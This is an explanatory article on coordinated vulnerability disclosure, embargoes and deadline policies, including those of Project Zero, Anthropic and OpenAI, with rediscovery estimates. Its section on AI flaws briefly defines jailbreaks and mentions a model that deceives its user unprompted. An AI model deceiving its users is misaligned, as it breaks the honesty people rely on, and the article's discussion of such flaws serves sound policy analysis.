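# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and embargoes for AI findings

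## What coordinated disclosure is and how it came about

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the usual way to disclose security vulnerabilities in software. A vulnerability is a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker can use to cause harm. The person who finds one reports it privately to whoever can fix it, waits for a fix or a set date, and then publishes the finding. The practice came out of decades of argument between security researchers and software companies. AI developers and the researchers who test their models now argue over how much of it applies to AI.

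Suppose a small company makes a program that clinics use to book appointments. In March, a university researcher notices that a malformed request makes the program return another clinic's appointment list. The researcher is called the finder, and the company is the vendor, which in this field means anyone who makes or maintains a product, even for free. The finder writes an exploit, a few lines of code that reproduce the fault, and emails the company's support address.

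After two weeks without an answer, she takes the report to a coordinator, a third party that passes reports between finders and vendors and often has better contacts. The coordinator reaches the right engineer. All three agree to tell nobody else until the company releases a repair or until 10 June, whichever comes first. Their agreement is an embargo, and 10 June is the disclosure deadline, when the finder publishes even if there is no repair.

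The company's engineers reproduce the fault, judge it serious and write a patch, an update that corrects the code. The finder tests it and sees that a second page of the program has the same mistake. On 20 May the company releases a better patch with a short public notice, and she publishes her own account the same day.

The patch protects a clinic's patients only once the clinic's IT staff, the deployers, install it on their own copy of the program. Some do so that evening. One clinic doesn't install it until September, and until then its receptionists and patients, the end users, depend on a program whose fault is public knowledge. The time between the release of a fix and its installation is called the patch gap. The months before May were also risky, because somebody else could have found the same fault independently, which security researchers call rediscovery, and kept quiet about it.

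*The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) divides a disclosure case into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and triage (checking the report and ranking its urgency), remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The phases can repeat or change order. In this account, a case ends only when the people who know of the vulnerability have no one else to tell and no further action to take.

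### The finder's four choices

The finder in the clinic case could have acted differently at the start, and a graph from the security writer Bruce Schneier helps compare her options. *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) describes a graph of the danger from a single vulnerability over time. Danger is low while nobody knows of the fault and climbs as knowledge spreads. It jumps when somebody writes a tool that lets unskilled people exploit the fault, then falls after the patch, though never to zero, since many machines stay unpatched. Schneier calls the area under this curve the "window of exposure", and a good disclosure practice makes it small. Nobody has measured such a curve for a typical bug, but the graph is still useful for separating two ways to shrink the area: limiting who knows about the fault, which keeps the curve low, and getting the fault fixed sooner, which shortens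 it.

She could stay silent. Attackers would then learn nothing from her, but the vendor wouldn't know to fix the fault, the clinics would keep trusting the program, and an attacker who found the fault independently could exploit it. Some finders stay silent in the hope that nobody malicious will find the same fault. It is hard to know how often they are right because, as Householder and colleagues point out, the outcomes of non-disclosure are by definition hidden.

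Full disclosure, as its supporters call it, means publishing everything at once. Attackers and defenders learn of the fault at the same time. Clinics can then switch the program off or demand a repair, which helps if criminals already knew of the fault. If they did not, they learn of it before a patch exists. The vendor has a very strong incentive to hurry, perhaps too strong, because a vendor in a hurry cuts testing. Microsoft, which tests each update against a vast range of customer machines, warned in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that a failure rate of even 1% could affect millions of its customers.

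The finder could also tell only the vendor and wait as long as it takes to release a patch. If the vendor is diligent, this is the safest course for users, who learn of the flaw when they receive the patch. But it weakens the vendor's incentive to fix the flaw. In January 2007, Schneier's *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* described vulnerabilities as largely an externality for a software company, meaning that the harm falls on its customers. The company itself suffers from bad publicity, and a finder who promises indefinite silence removes that pressure.

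The last option is to tell the vendor and publish by a set date. The vendor gets a head start but cannot keep the fault secret by ignoring the report. Schneier held that the threat of publication works almost as well as publication, but only as long as finders are willing to carry it out. This option also has drawbacks. An attacker who already knows of the fault can use it throughout the waiting period, and if the date arrives without a patch, users are as exposed as they would have been after immediate publication, only later.

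### How the deadline became normal

At first, most finders reported vulnerabilities privately and set no deadline for a fix. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, hit about 6,000 computers on the early internet, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). The next month DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. DARPA (1988) wanted the team to bring experts together in an emergency and to serve as a central point for identifying and repairing vulnerabilities. The team's coordination centre, CERT/CC, became the best-known vulnerability coordinator.

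In its early years CERT/CC checked each report, alerted the vendors and published once a fix existed. According to Schneier, vendors felt no urgency because nothing was published before a fix, and many vulnerabilities stayed open for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public. By 1994 the complaint was familiar on Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted vulnerabilities openly. The software engineer Paul Vixie defended CERT/CC there, arguing that it did good whenever it reached vendors before everybody knew of a bug. Matthew Gream (1994) replied that the underground was often exploiting the bug during the wait, and alleged that CERT/CC had known of one password-stealing program for about 18 months before it warned anyone. His allegation is one critic's account of one case, but his reply identifies the assumption behind the secrecy, that attackers did not already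 know about the vulnerabilities.

In October 2000, CERT/CC softened its position and adopted a policy of publishing every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). It would publish earlier if a vulnerability was under active attack, and later if fixing it required a hard change, such as a change to a technical standard. It still would not distribute exploits, since in its experience they helped few people and harmed many. It justified publishing unpatched vulnerabilities by arguing that, without a dependable route to publication, finders would go public on their own to force vendors to act.

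Government Technology's *CERT Crafts New Policy for Publishing Software Flaws* collected reactions from both sides. Elias Levy of SecurityFocus, a firm that published exploits, welcomed the change but thought it did not go far enough, because many vendors dismissed a fault as "theoretical" until somebody wrote working attack code. Allan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training body, objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days".

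The dispute over full disclosure peaked in 2001, when Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, published *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. Culp (2001) blamed researchers for giving attackers the means to write five recent worms, including Code Red and Nimda. He pointed out that the worms used techniques researchers had published, in some cases with identical code and file names. Schneier replied within weeks that the industry had ignored security until full disclosure forced it to pay attention, and would do so again if secrecy returned.

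Neither man had much evidence beyond experience for the larger claim, and Culp complicates his own case by noting in his essay that vendors had released patches for these faults before the worms appeared, in some instances a year before. A longer silence before the patch would therefore have changed little. Withholding the attack details after the patch, or getting people to install it, might have helped, but those remedies are different from keeping the vulnerability itself secret.

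In February 2002, Steve Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake put the compromise in writing in a draft they submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) gave duties to both sides. The vendor would acknowledge a report within 7 days and try to resolve the fault within 30, and would give the finder specific reasons if it could not. The finder would grant more time to a vendor acting in good faith, and after the fix would hold back details useful to attackers for up to another 30 days so that customers could install it. Christey and Wysopal did not think this grace period would fully protect customers, since anyone with the patch could compare the old code with the new and infer what was wrong. They withdrew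 the draft from the standards body in March 2002 (Fisher, 2002, *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*), but the procedure still spread as custom.

Coordinated disclosure was then called "responsible disclosure", a name that remained contentious because it implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible. The name was also ambiguous about timing. Katie Moussouris wrote for Microsoft in July 2010 that most vendors took it to mean telling only the vendor until a patch was ready. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced the term with the present one and accepted that the finder and vendor might publish early, together, if attacks had begun, but it did not accept a fixed deadline.

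In 2010, Google called on other researchers to adopt disclosure deadlines to speed up vendors (iTnews, 2010). Tavis Ormandy, a Google researcher, had recently published a Microsoft flaw five days after reporting it. Critics called this reckless, and Ormandy replied that he had spent the five days trying to negotiate a fix within 60 days (iTnews, 2010). Google's own bug-hunting team, Project Zero, later made such deadlines famous.

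"Coordinated disclosure" has meant disclosure either with or without a deadline, and the version with a deadline has largely become standard. By 2017 Householder and colleagues put the normal deadline at 45 to 90 days, though they advised both sides to treat it as a starting point for negotiation. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), a CERT/CC manager told a US Senate committee that disclosure between one finder and one vendor was largely a solved problem. Disclosure involving many vendors was not, as the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown had just shown.

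### What an embargo is, and what it is not

Under an embargo, a few people know about a vulnerability before it is disclosed to everyone else. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* define an embargo as an informal agreement among the participants in a case not to publish until some future point. They require an exact end date and time, forbid repeated extensions that would delay publication indefinitely, and recommend a length of a few days to a few months. They also recommend telling only as many people as the fix requires, because embargoes are more likely to fail as they grow longer and include more people. Red Hat, a large vendor of open-source software, typically aims for embargoes of under 30 days.

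An embargo can end on a set date or when some other condition is met. CERT/CC's *Policy Formalization* uses the broader term "exit condition", which might be the release of a patch. The embargo in the clinic case had both a date and a patch condition, and the date mattered because the vendor controlled the patch's release.

Only reputation enforces an embargo agreement. Participants may refuse the terms or leave when they like, but others may then leave them out next time. Under CERT/CC's rules, the end of an embargo allows participants to publish but doesn't require them to. The promise that everyone will know later therefore depends on at least one participant who wants to publish and is free to.

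Classification differs from coordinated disclosure in nearly every way. When a government classifies a document, the law restricts it to people with official clearance, and the government can prosecute those who leak it. The restriction can last for decades, and the government decides when to lift it, so an outsider who supplied the information has no release date to rely on.

Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and embargoes are similar in everyday use and easily confused. An NDA is a contract that forbids revealing a finding, often in return for payment and with legal penalties for a breach. An NDA that expired on a fixed day would work much like an embargo, except that a court could enforce it. Under an NDA with no end date, the vendor may well repair the fault, but the finder can never say that it existed, and the vendor no longer faces the threat of publication that originally pushed vendors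 to act. Householder and colleagues therefore list NDAs under "no disclosure", as a way of enforcing it.

### The same terms for AI models

The distinction matters for AI because the bug bounties of leading AI companies (schemes that pay for reports) rely on NDAs with no end date, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, and users reach it over the internet without having a copy. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. The developer cannot recall or update the downloaded copies.

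The developer of a hosted model is often both its vendor and its deployer. It can change the system for everybody at once, with almost no delay between releasing a fix and users receiving it. This removes one of the ordinary reasons for publishing, since a software vendor must announce a fault so that its customers know to install the patch. Householder and colleagues observe that operators of online services can repair many faults in place and often never disclose them. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working as before.

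Safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse of a model. For example, a developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry most about universal jailbreaks, which researchers have found even in the most advanced models. They also consider a narrow jailbreak dangerous if it gets the model to help with a high-risk subject such as cyberattacks.

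Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability depends on how broadly one defines the word. Householder and colleagues use it for a set of conditions or behaviours that allows somebody to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A jailbreak fits that definition well enough if a developer's rules against misuse count as such a policy. Other failings of AI models fit it badly. A model that gives a patient the wrong dose, or deceives its user unprompted, may do serious harm without an attacker. The wider term for AI is therefore "flaw", which means any condition or behaviour that breaks a system's safety, security or other policy, with or without an attacker.

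## How the disclosure deadline works

The researcher in the clinic case agreed her deadline with the vendor. Organisations that report many vulnerabilities usually publish a standing policy instead and apply it to every vendor. The best known belongs to Google's Project Zero. From 2021 until November 2026, it gave vendors 90 days to release a fix, then waited another 30 days before publishing the technical details. Project Zero has since replaced this "90+30" rule, but it is still a useful first example because it had nearly all the parts a deadline policy can have.

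### From the report to publication

The disclosure period starts when the finder sends the report to the vendor. Project Zero (2019) states the deadline in that report, along with a detailed technical description of the vulnerability. The days between discovery and the report don't count toward the deadline, although an attacker could find the same vulnerability in that time.

The 90-day deadline no longer applies once a fix is available to users. Under its *90+30 policy*, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix was released, to give users time to install it. It therefore published on day 77 if the vendor released a fix on day 47, and on day 113 if the fix came on day 83. If there was no fix, Project Zero published on day 90.

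When a vendor replied that it could not or would not fix a bug, Project Zero published the report without waiting for the deadline, along with its own assessment of the reply. It reasoned that a bug the vendor won't patch no longer counts as a vulnerability for disclosure purposes, and people discuss ordinary bugs openly. The team said that vendors assessed its reports noticeably better as a result.

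Project Zero introduced deadline extensions after a public dispute. On 29 December 2014 it released the details of an unpatched Windows vulnerability, and in the following weeks it released two more just before Microsoft could issue patches, as SecurityWeek reported. In February 2015 the team began moving deadlines that fell on a weekend or a US public holiday to the next working day. It also gave vendors 14 more days if they committed to releasing a fix within that time, which helped a vendor whose monthly patch release fell two days after the deadline. A vendor that expected to need more than 104 days in total got no extension. An extension that grew with the expected delay would have rewarded slow work, though the fixed limit may seem harsh on vendors with difficult bugs.

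Only Project Zero could grant more time beyond those 14 days, and it lists 10 exceptions in 2,103 cases. One is Spectre and Meltdown, which stayed under embargo for 216 days.

When attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, Google cuts the period to 7 days, because each further day of secrecy lets them compromise more devices and accounts. A week may be too short for a patch, but Google argues that it is long enough for the vendor to publish advice, such as switching off a service or restricting access to it. If the vendor has released neither a patch nor advice by then, Google supports publishing the vulnerability so that users can protect themselves. Project Zero has sometimes exceeded this deadline. Four of its ten exceptions concerned vulnerabilities under attack, and those cases lasted between 23 and 101 days.

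The countdown to disclosure also continues while a vendor doesn't answer, and the finder can use that time to look for another way to reach the vendor. The AI developer Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to find vulnerabilities in other people's software, now asks an outside coordinator for help after 30 days without a reply. Starting in January 2027, it will ask after 15 days, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Involving the coordinator doesn't pause the countdown.

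### Why finders set the date in advance

Suppose a vendor asks for three more weeks on day 90. Considered alone, this request gives the finder a good reason to agree, because publishing now would expose users who might have a patch in three weeks. But the same argument will apply if the patch still isn't ready then. A vendor that expects the finder to reason this way has little reason to hurry, so the threat of publication stops working.

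A finder who announces the disclosure date at the start and keeps to it in every case gives up the option of extending it, which vendors could otherwise exploit. Giving way even once shows other vendors that the date is negotiable.

Before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Project Zero recalls that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Vendors have done much better under deadlines. The team counted 1,927 vulnerabilities between February 2015, when the 14-day extension began, and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and 238 more within the extension. Project Zero published the other 60, about 3%, without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster than before, measured over seven years of bugs in the same product, and another released security updates twice as often.

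These figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the deadline. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline, so some of its faster fixes may have delayed fixes for bugs reported by others.

### The economics of a deadline

Economists have modelled why vendors delay patches. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) treated the deadline as the end of a protected period set by a public body such as CERT/CC. Once the body has set this period, during which it keeps the vulnerability secret, the vendor decides when to release a patch.

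In simplified notation, the vendor picks a patch date *t* that minimises *C*(*t*) + *λL*(*t*, *T*), where *T* is the length of the protected period. *C* is the cost of producing the patch, which is higher when the vendor has to rush, and *L* is customers' loss from attacks. The vendor bears a share *λ* of that loss, for example through lost sales, while society as a whole bears *C* + *L*. Because *λ* is normally less than one, the vendor patches later than would be best for society.

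Suppose, for illustration, that each week of delay in patching a vulnerability saves the vendor $50,000, because its engineers can keep to their normal work, and costs its customers $200,000 in expected attacks. If the vendor bears a tenth of that loss, delay costs it only $20,000 a week, so it waits. Once the vulnerability is published, expected attacks might cost customers $1 million a week, of which the vendor would bear $100,000. A publication deadline therefore gives the vendor a strong reason to finish the patch before that date.

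With the same numbers, a deadline can also be too short. If the engineers need eight weeks however hard they work, a four-week deadline exposes customers to four of the million-dollar weeks without bringing the patch any sooner. The best period therefore lies between immediate publication and the date the vendor would choose. Arora and colleagues also found that a longer protected period does not always produce a better patch.

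*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to estimate how publishing a vulnerability affects when vendors patch it. Publication raised the chance that a vendor still without a patch would release one at a given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also responded faster to more severe vulnerabilities, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

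This is better evidence than a single team's before-and-after record, but the estimate covers vulnerabilities that were already public, whereas a deadline is supposed to work through the threat of publication. It does support the assumption behind that threat, that vendors dislike having a public, unpatched vulnerability and will work to avoid it.

### Three current policies

Anthropic and Project Zero announced shorter deadlines within three days of each other in November 2026. The table compares their policies with OpenAI's. Each organisation's policy covers vulnerabilities it finds in other people's software. The details come from Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*; Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*; and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

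| | Project Zero | Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | No fixed period; usually waits for the vendor's consent |
| Extensions | None by rule; rare exceptions | 14 days if the vendor is making progress; more for unusually hard fixes | No deadline to extend |
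| Attackers already exploiting it | Google's 7-day policy | 7 days, with 7 more on request | May publish without consent |
| Vendor does not answer | Publishes on the date | Asks a coordinator for help after 15 days; publishes on the date | May publish, or inform coordinators and government agencies |
| Technical details after a patch | On the original date | Usually 30 days after the patch | Usually with the vendor's consent |

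Project Zero's new rule, "Full 90", is the simplest. The team publishes 90 days after the report, whether the fix came early, late or not at all. Compared with 90+30, this favours vendors that patch early. A vendor that releases a fix on day 47 now has 43 days before the details appear instead of 30, while one that releases a fix on day 83 has 7.

Project Zero had tried this before, in a 2020 trial under the same name. It hoped that vendors who wanted more time for users to install a patch would finish the patch sooner. Willis (2021) found no significant shift in patch times, and vendors kept complaining that details appeared before most users had updated. In response, Project Zero added the separate 30 days.

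Silvanovich brought the old rule back for different reasons. Attackers can now use large language models to turn a patch into an exploit almost at once, so she thinks secrecy after a patch is largely an illusion and can put users at risk. She also wanted a rule that software could apply without negotiation. Her team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it often had to write to a vendor several times to agree on what counted as a fix. Project Zero will still track fixes, but they no longer affect the disclosure date.

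Anthropic still waits after a patch is released before publishing details, but it has cut the delay from 45 days to 30. The delay gives users time to install the fix before detailed attack instructions are public. Anthropic may shorten it if the details are already public, or lengthen it if a patch is unusually hard to deploy. Neither announcement included figures on how often attackers reconstruct a vulnerability from a patch within 30 days, which are needed to judge whether the delay is the right length.

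OpenAI does not commit to a strict timeline and usually publishes only when the vendor agrees, which is close to the custom that deadlines replaced. It reserves the right to publish anyway in several situations, including when a vendor has not acted "with appropriate diligence" or when publication is essential to protect users or the public interest. This policy gives a vendor more time to fix a hard problem, but it puts less pressure on a slow vendor than a fixed date would, because the vendor can't tell when OpenAI will publish without its agreement. OpenAI wrote the policy in September 2025 and expected to change it substantially as AI automated more security research.

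### One report under Anthropic's old and new rules

Suppose Anthropic finds a high-severity vulnerability in an open-source program and reports it to the maintainer on 1 March 2027. The old rules will no longer apply to new reports by then, but the dates they would have set show how much has changed.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| No reply: Anthropic asks a coordinator for help | 31 March | 16 March |
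| Deadline | 30 May | 31 March |
| Deadline with a 14-day extension | 13 June | 14 April |
| Deadline if the severity were medium | 30 May | 15 April |
| Full details if the patch comes out on 22 March | 6 May | 21 April |

If a maintainer releases a patch on 22 March, the new rules only bring the full details forward by 15 days. If the patch isn't ready until 20 April, it would have arrived 40 days before the deadline under the old rules. Under the new rules, Anthropic publishes before the patch is released, on 31 March or, if the maintainer obtains an extension, on 14 April. The vulnerability is then public and unpatched for at least six days.

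Anthropic will agree a timeline with the vendor if the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, or if the fix requires a change to a technical standard. It also exempts findings that no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, noted that the company had not stated which deadline those findings follow.

The policy is unclear about how much Anthropic will publish when a patch comes out. Anthropic aims to share details at the deadline or when a patch is released, "whichever comes first", but also to wait before publishing full technical details of a patched vulnerability. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* called the same wording in the old policy contradictory. The two statements are consistent if the first refers to a brief notice and the second to the full account,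 but maintainers would still have to guess how much the notice will reveal.

Enforcing the deadline has been a bigger problem than wording it. In June 2026 Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, counted 10 findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication, and another 168 were due to reach it within a month. In November Anthropic confirmed that it still held overdue reports of high and critical severity, and gave their maintainers 30 more days. Zorz pointed out that those vulnerabilities had already outlasted a deadline three times as long. Project Zero's deadlines are believable because it has a near-perfect record of enforcing them, which Anthropic doesn't have yet. Vendors will care more about whether Anthropic publishes the overdue reports when the 30 days run out than about the length of the deadline in its policy.

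### Should severe vulnerabilities have shorter deadlines?

Anthropic gives vendors 15 fewer days for critical and high-severity vulnerabilities than for others, while Project Zero gives every vulnerability the same period. Silvanovich argues that severity, which measures how much harm an attacker could do, has no bearing on how likely an attacker is to find the vulnerability.

Her premise is probably a little too strong, since attackers have more reason to look for bugs that let them take over a machine than for bugs that only crash a program. Even if it holds, severity could still matter. The expected harm from another week of secrecy is the chance that an attacker finds the vulnerability that week, multiplied by the damage the attacker could do, which rises with severity.

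A better argument for Project Zero's position is that severity increases both the harm from keeping an unpatched vulnerability secret and the harm from publishing it. Knowing the severity is therefore little help to a finder choosing a disclosure date.

A shorter deadline for the most severe bugs shows the vendor which ones are urgent and pushes its engineers, who can work on only so many at once, to start there. This matters more for Anthropic than for Project Zero, whose tracker contains only vulnerabilities of substantial severity. Anthropic reports many that it rates medium or low, often to small open-source projects, and a uniform 30-day deadline would push volunteers to rush fixes for trivial bugs alongside dangerous ones.

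When a deadline depends on severity, people can dispute the severity rating. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's assessment, so a maintainer who rates a bug medium instead of high gains 15 days. Relying on the finder's rating is also risky. Garrity noted that Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude rated vulnerabilities as more severe than outside reviewers did. Project Zero avoids these disputes by using the same period for every bug, which helps a team that wants to automate its policy.

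### How fast to shorten the deadline

Both organisations shortened their deadlines because AI has made it more likely that two parties will find the same bug. Silvanovich consulted the vendors that receive most of Project Zero's reports, and their main worry was that a sudden cut would expose unfixed vulnerabilities to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that an aggressive deadline would lead vendors to fix Project Zero's bugs before more severe ones reported by others, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying.

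Project Zero replied with a schedule of fixed dates. It gives vendors 81 days' notice before the deadline shortens to 60 days and nearly 14 months' notice before it shortens to 30. That answers the first and last objections reasonably well, if vendors use the time. It does less about the second, because reports with a deadline still get priority over those without one, even when the deadline is shortened gradually. Project Zero had earlier suggested that other finders adopt deadlines too, which would spread the pressure more evenly but increase it overall.

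The team has promised gradual change before. In 2021, Willis expected that it could move to 84 and 28 days the following year. Both numbers are multiples of seven, chosen so that fewer deadlines would fall on a weekend. But the 90-day deadline stayed in place for five more years. This time the dates are public, so a retreat would be easier to notice.

Anthropic is cutting its disclosure deadline for serious bugs from 90 days to 30, with 46 days' notice. This is a faster change than Project Zero's, which relies on a slow schedule. Anthropic relies instead on helping individual maintainers, by sending a suggested patch where it can and agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it many reports.

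The remaining risk is that fixes don't speed up enough. Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unfixed vulnerabilities barely helped attackers. Its reports typically described only one of several bugs that a working attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could usually manage without the report. AI weakens that argument because it reduces the skill and time needed to turn a report into an attack. It therefore makes publishing without a patch more dangerous, even though it also makes secrecy less reliable.

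The number of unfixed vulnerabilities could also grow. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities that Project Zero counted between 2015 and 2025, 298, or about 15%, had no fix by day 90. Some of those vendors would surely have finished sooner without the option of an extension, but a 30-day limit is far stricter than anything in that record. The open-source projects that receive Anthropic's reports are further behind. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to them and knew of patches for 629.

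## How long a finding stays secret

An embargo protects users from an attacker only until that attacker discovers the vulnerability independently. After that, secrecy keeps defenders from learning that they are in danger. The right length for an embargo therefore depends heavily on how soon someone else is likely to discover the same vulnerability.

### The chance of rediscovery

The simplest model makes rediscovery equally likely on every day until it happens. If *r* is the daily rate, the chance that somebody else has found the vulnerability by day *T* is

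1 − e^(−*rT*)

A yearly estimate is enough to work out *r*. If the chance of rediscovery is 5.7% a year, *r* is about 0.00016 a day, and the chance over 90 days is about 1.4%. The table gives the same calculation for two higher rates.

| Assumed chance of rediscovery | By day 7 | By day 14 | By day 30 | By day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 50% a year | 1.3% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 16% |
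| 50% a month | 15% | 28% | 50% | 88% |

The 5.7% figure comes from a study of vulnerabilities found before 2017, and the other two rates are illustrative. A 90-day embargo almost always holds at the lowest rate and usually fails at the highest, although a one-week embargo still holds about 85% of the time at the highest rate.

Someone who rediscovers a vulnerability may be an honest researcher who reports it to the same vendor, so the chance that an attacker has it is lower than the chance of rediscovery. But embargoes also fail for reasons unrelated to rediscovery. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) gives the example of KRACK, a set of Wi-Fi vulnerabilities whose embargo broke when the OpenBSD project published its fixes without regard to other vendors.

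### When waiting stops helping

Suppose a vulnerability has no fix yet. Let *S* be users' daily loss when attackers secretly know about it, *P* their daily loss when it is public, and *q* the chance that attackers already know about it. Users lose *qS* on average for each day it is kept secret and *P* for each day it is public, so waiting is better as long as *q* is below *P*/*S*.

This rule favours publication only if *S* is larger than *P*, and often it may not be. If users can protect themselves once they know of the vulnerability, *P* can be far below *S*. If they can only wait for a patch, *P* is probably at least as large as *S*, and the finder should stay silent until the patch is ready.

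Combining the rule with the formula for rediscovery gives the day on which waiting stops being better:

*T* = −ln(1 − *P*/*S*) / *r*

Suppose that a public, unfixed vulnerability costs users $400,000 a day and a secretly exploited one costs them $1 million a day, so that *P*/*S* is 0.4. With a 50% monthly chance of rediscovery, the limit is about 22 days. With a 50% yearly chance, it is about 269 days, and at 5.7% a year it is almost nine years. These numbers are illustrative, but the limit depends heavily on the rediscovery rate.

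They also assume that attackers did not have the vulnerability on the day of the report. If there was already a 20% chance that attackers had it, the 22-day limit falls to about 12 days. Evidence of attacks raises *q* to 1, and the finder should then publish at once if *P* is below *S*. This is roughly the reasoning behind Google's 7-day deadline for vulnerabilities under attack.

The rule doesn't include the date of the fix because both kinds of loss end when users have the fix. Leaving it out is right only if the disclosure date doesn't affect the vendor, and supporters of deadlines say it does. The rule also omits the harm from a rushed, faulty patch and the option of warning users to switch something off without saying why.

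Finders can rarely estimate *S* or *P* with confidence, so the rule isn't much use for setting an exact date. It is more useful for identifying which points people disagree on when they argue about embargoes.

### Estimates from before AI

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery and reached very different figures. The lower figure came from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), published by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Ablon and Bogart studied the records of a private group that developed exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, which have no public fix. The records covered more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. For each exploit, Ablon and Bogart checked whether an outsider had since disclosed the vulnerability through a security patch or a public post.

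They then imagined an owner who checks this stockpile once a year and throws out whatever has become public. The median share thrown out at a yearly check was 5.76%, the source of the 5.7% figure. With a check every 90 days, the median was 0.87%. Over the full 14 years, outsiders exposed about 40% of the stockpile.

The yearly figure is probably too low for a newly found vulnerability, because a stockpile contains many that have survived for years and no longer includes the ones that were easy to find. Ablon and Bogart also followed 127 exploits from the day the group discovered each vulnerability. Outsiders had exposed 26 of them, about a fifth, within the first year. If those discoveries were spread evenly over the year, the chance of exposure in the first 90 days would be between 5% and 6%, several times the usually quoted 0.87%.

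Ablon and Bogart's data give some support to a constant rate of disclosure. They estimated the rate at 0.145 a year, or an average life of 6.9 years, and found no strong evidence that disclosure was more likely in any particular year. However, their constant-rate model overestimated survival in the first two years, the period that matters most for an embargo.

These figures all leave out secret rediscovery, because a vulnerability that a second attacker finds and keeps quiet about still looks undiscovered in the data. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made a related criticism, that the study examined how often zero-days become public, which was not quite the question that worried critics of government stockpiles.

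*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, from the records of four software projects and counted those that at least two separate parties had reported.

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
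| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Most duplicate reports arrived early. For Android, 13.9% of vulnerabilities had a second report within one month and 20.2% within three, compared with 6.9% and 9.5% for Chrome. At a constant rate, the three-month shares would have been 36% for Android and 19% for Chrome, so the previous formula, which assumes a constant rate, fits these records poorly.

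Rediscovery may slow over time because people quickly find the easy vulnerabilities again, leaving the hard ones. A vulnerability that has gone a month without a second report would then be less likely to be rediscovered than the formula suggests. But researchers also have little reason to report a vulnerability once the vendor has patched it, so some of the slowdown may only reflect missing reports. The data can't separate these explanations.

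The duplicate counts have errors in both directions. In the first version of their paper, Herr and his co-authors included duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had generated or that one person had submitted twice. Correcting this lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. Some of the remaining duplicates may not be fully independent, because researchers watch where others are finding bugs and search there too.

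Other errors make the rates too low. Attackers don't report what they find, and record-keeping is uneven. Two parties found Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

Herr and colleagues also obtained rediscovery figures by severity from Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties. Researchers had rediscovered 16.9% of vulnerabilities in the most severe category, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two. This casts some doubt on Silvanovich's argument that severity doesn't affect how likely an attacker is to find a vulnerability. The most severe ones may be harder to find.

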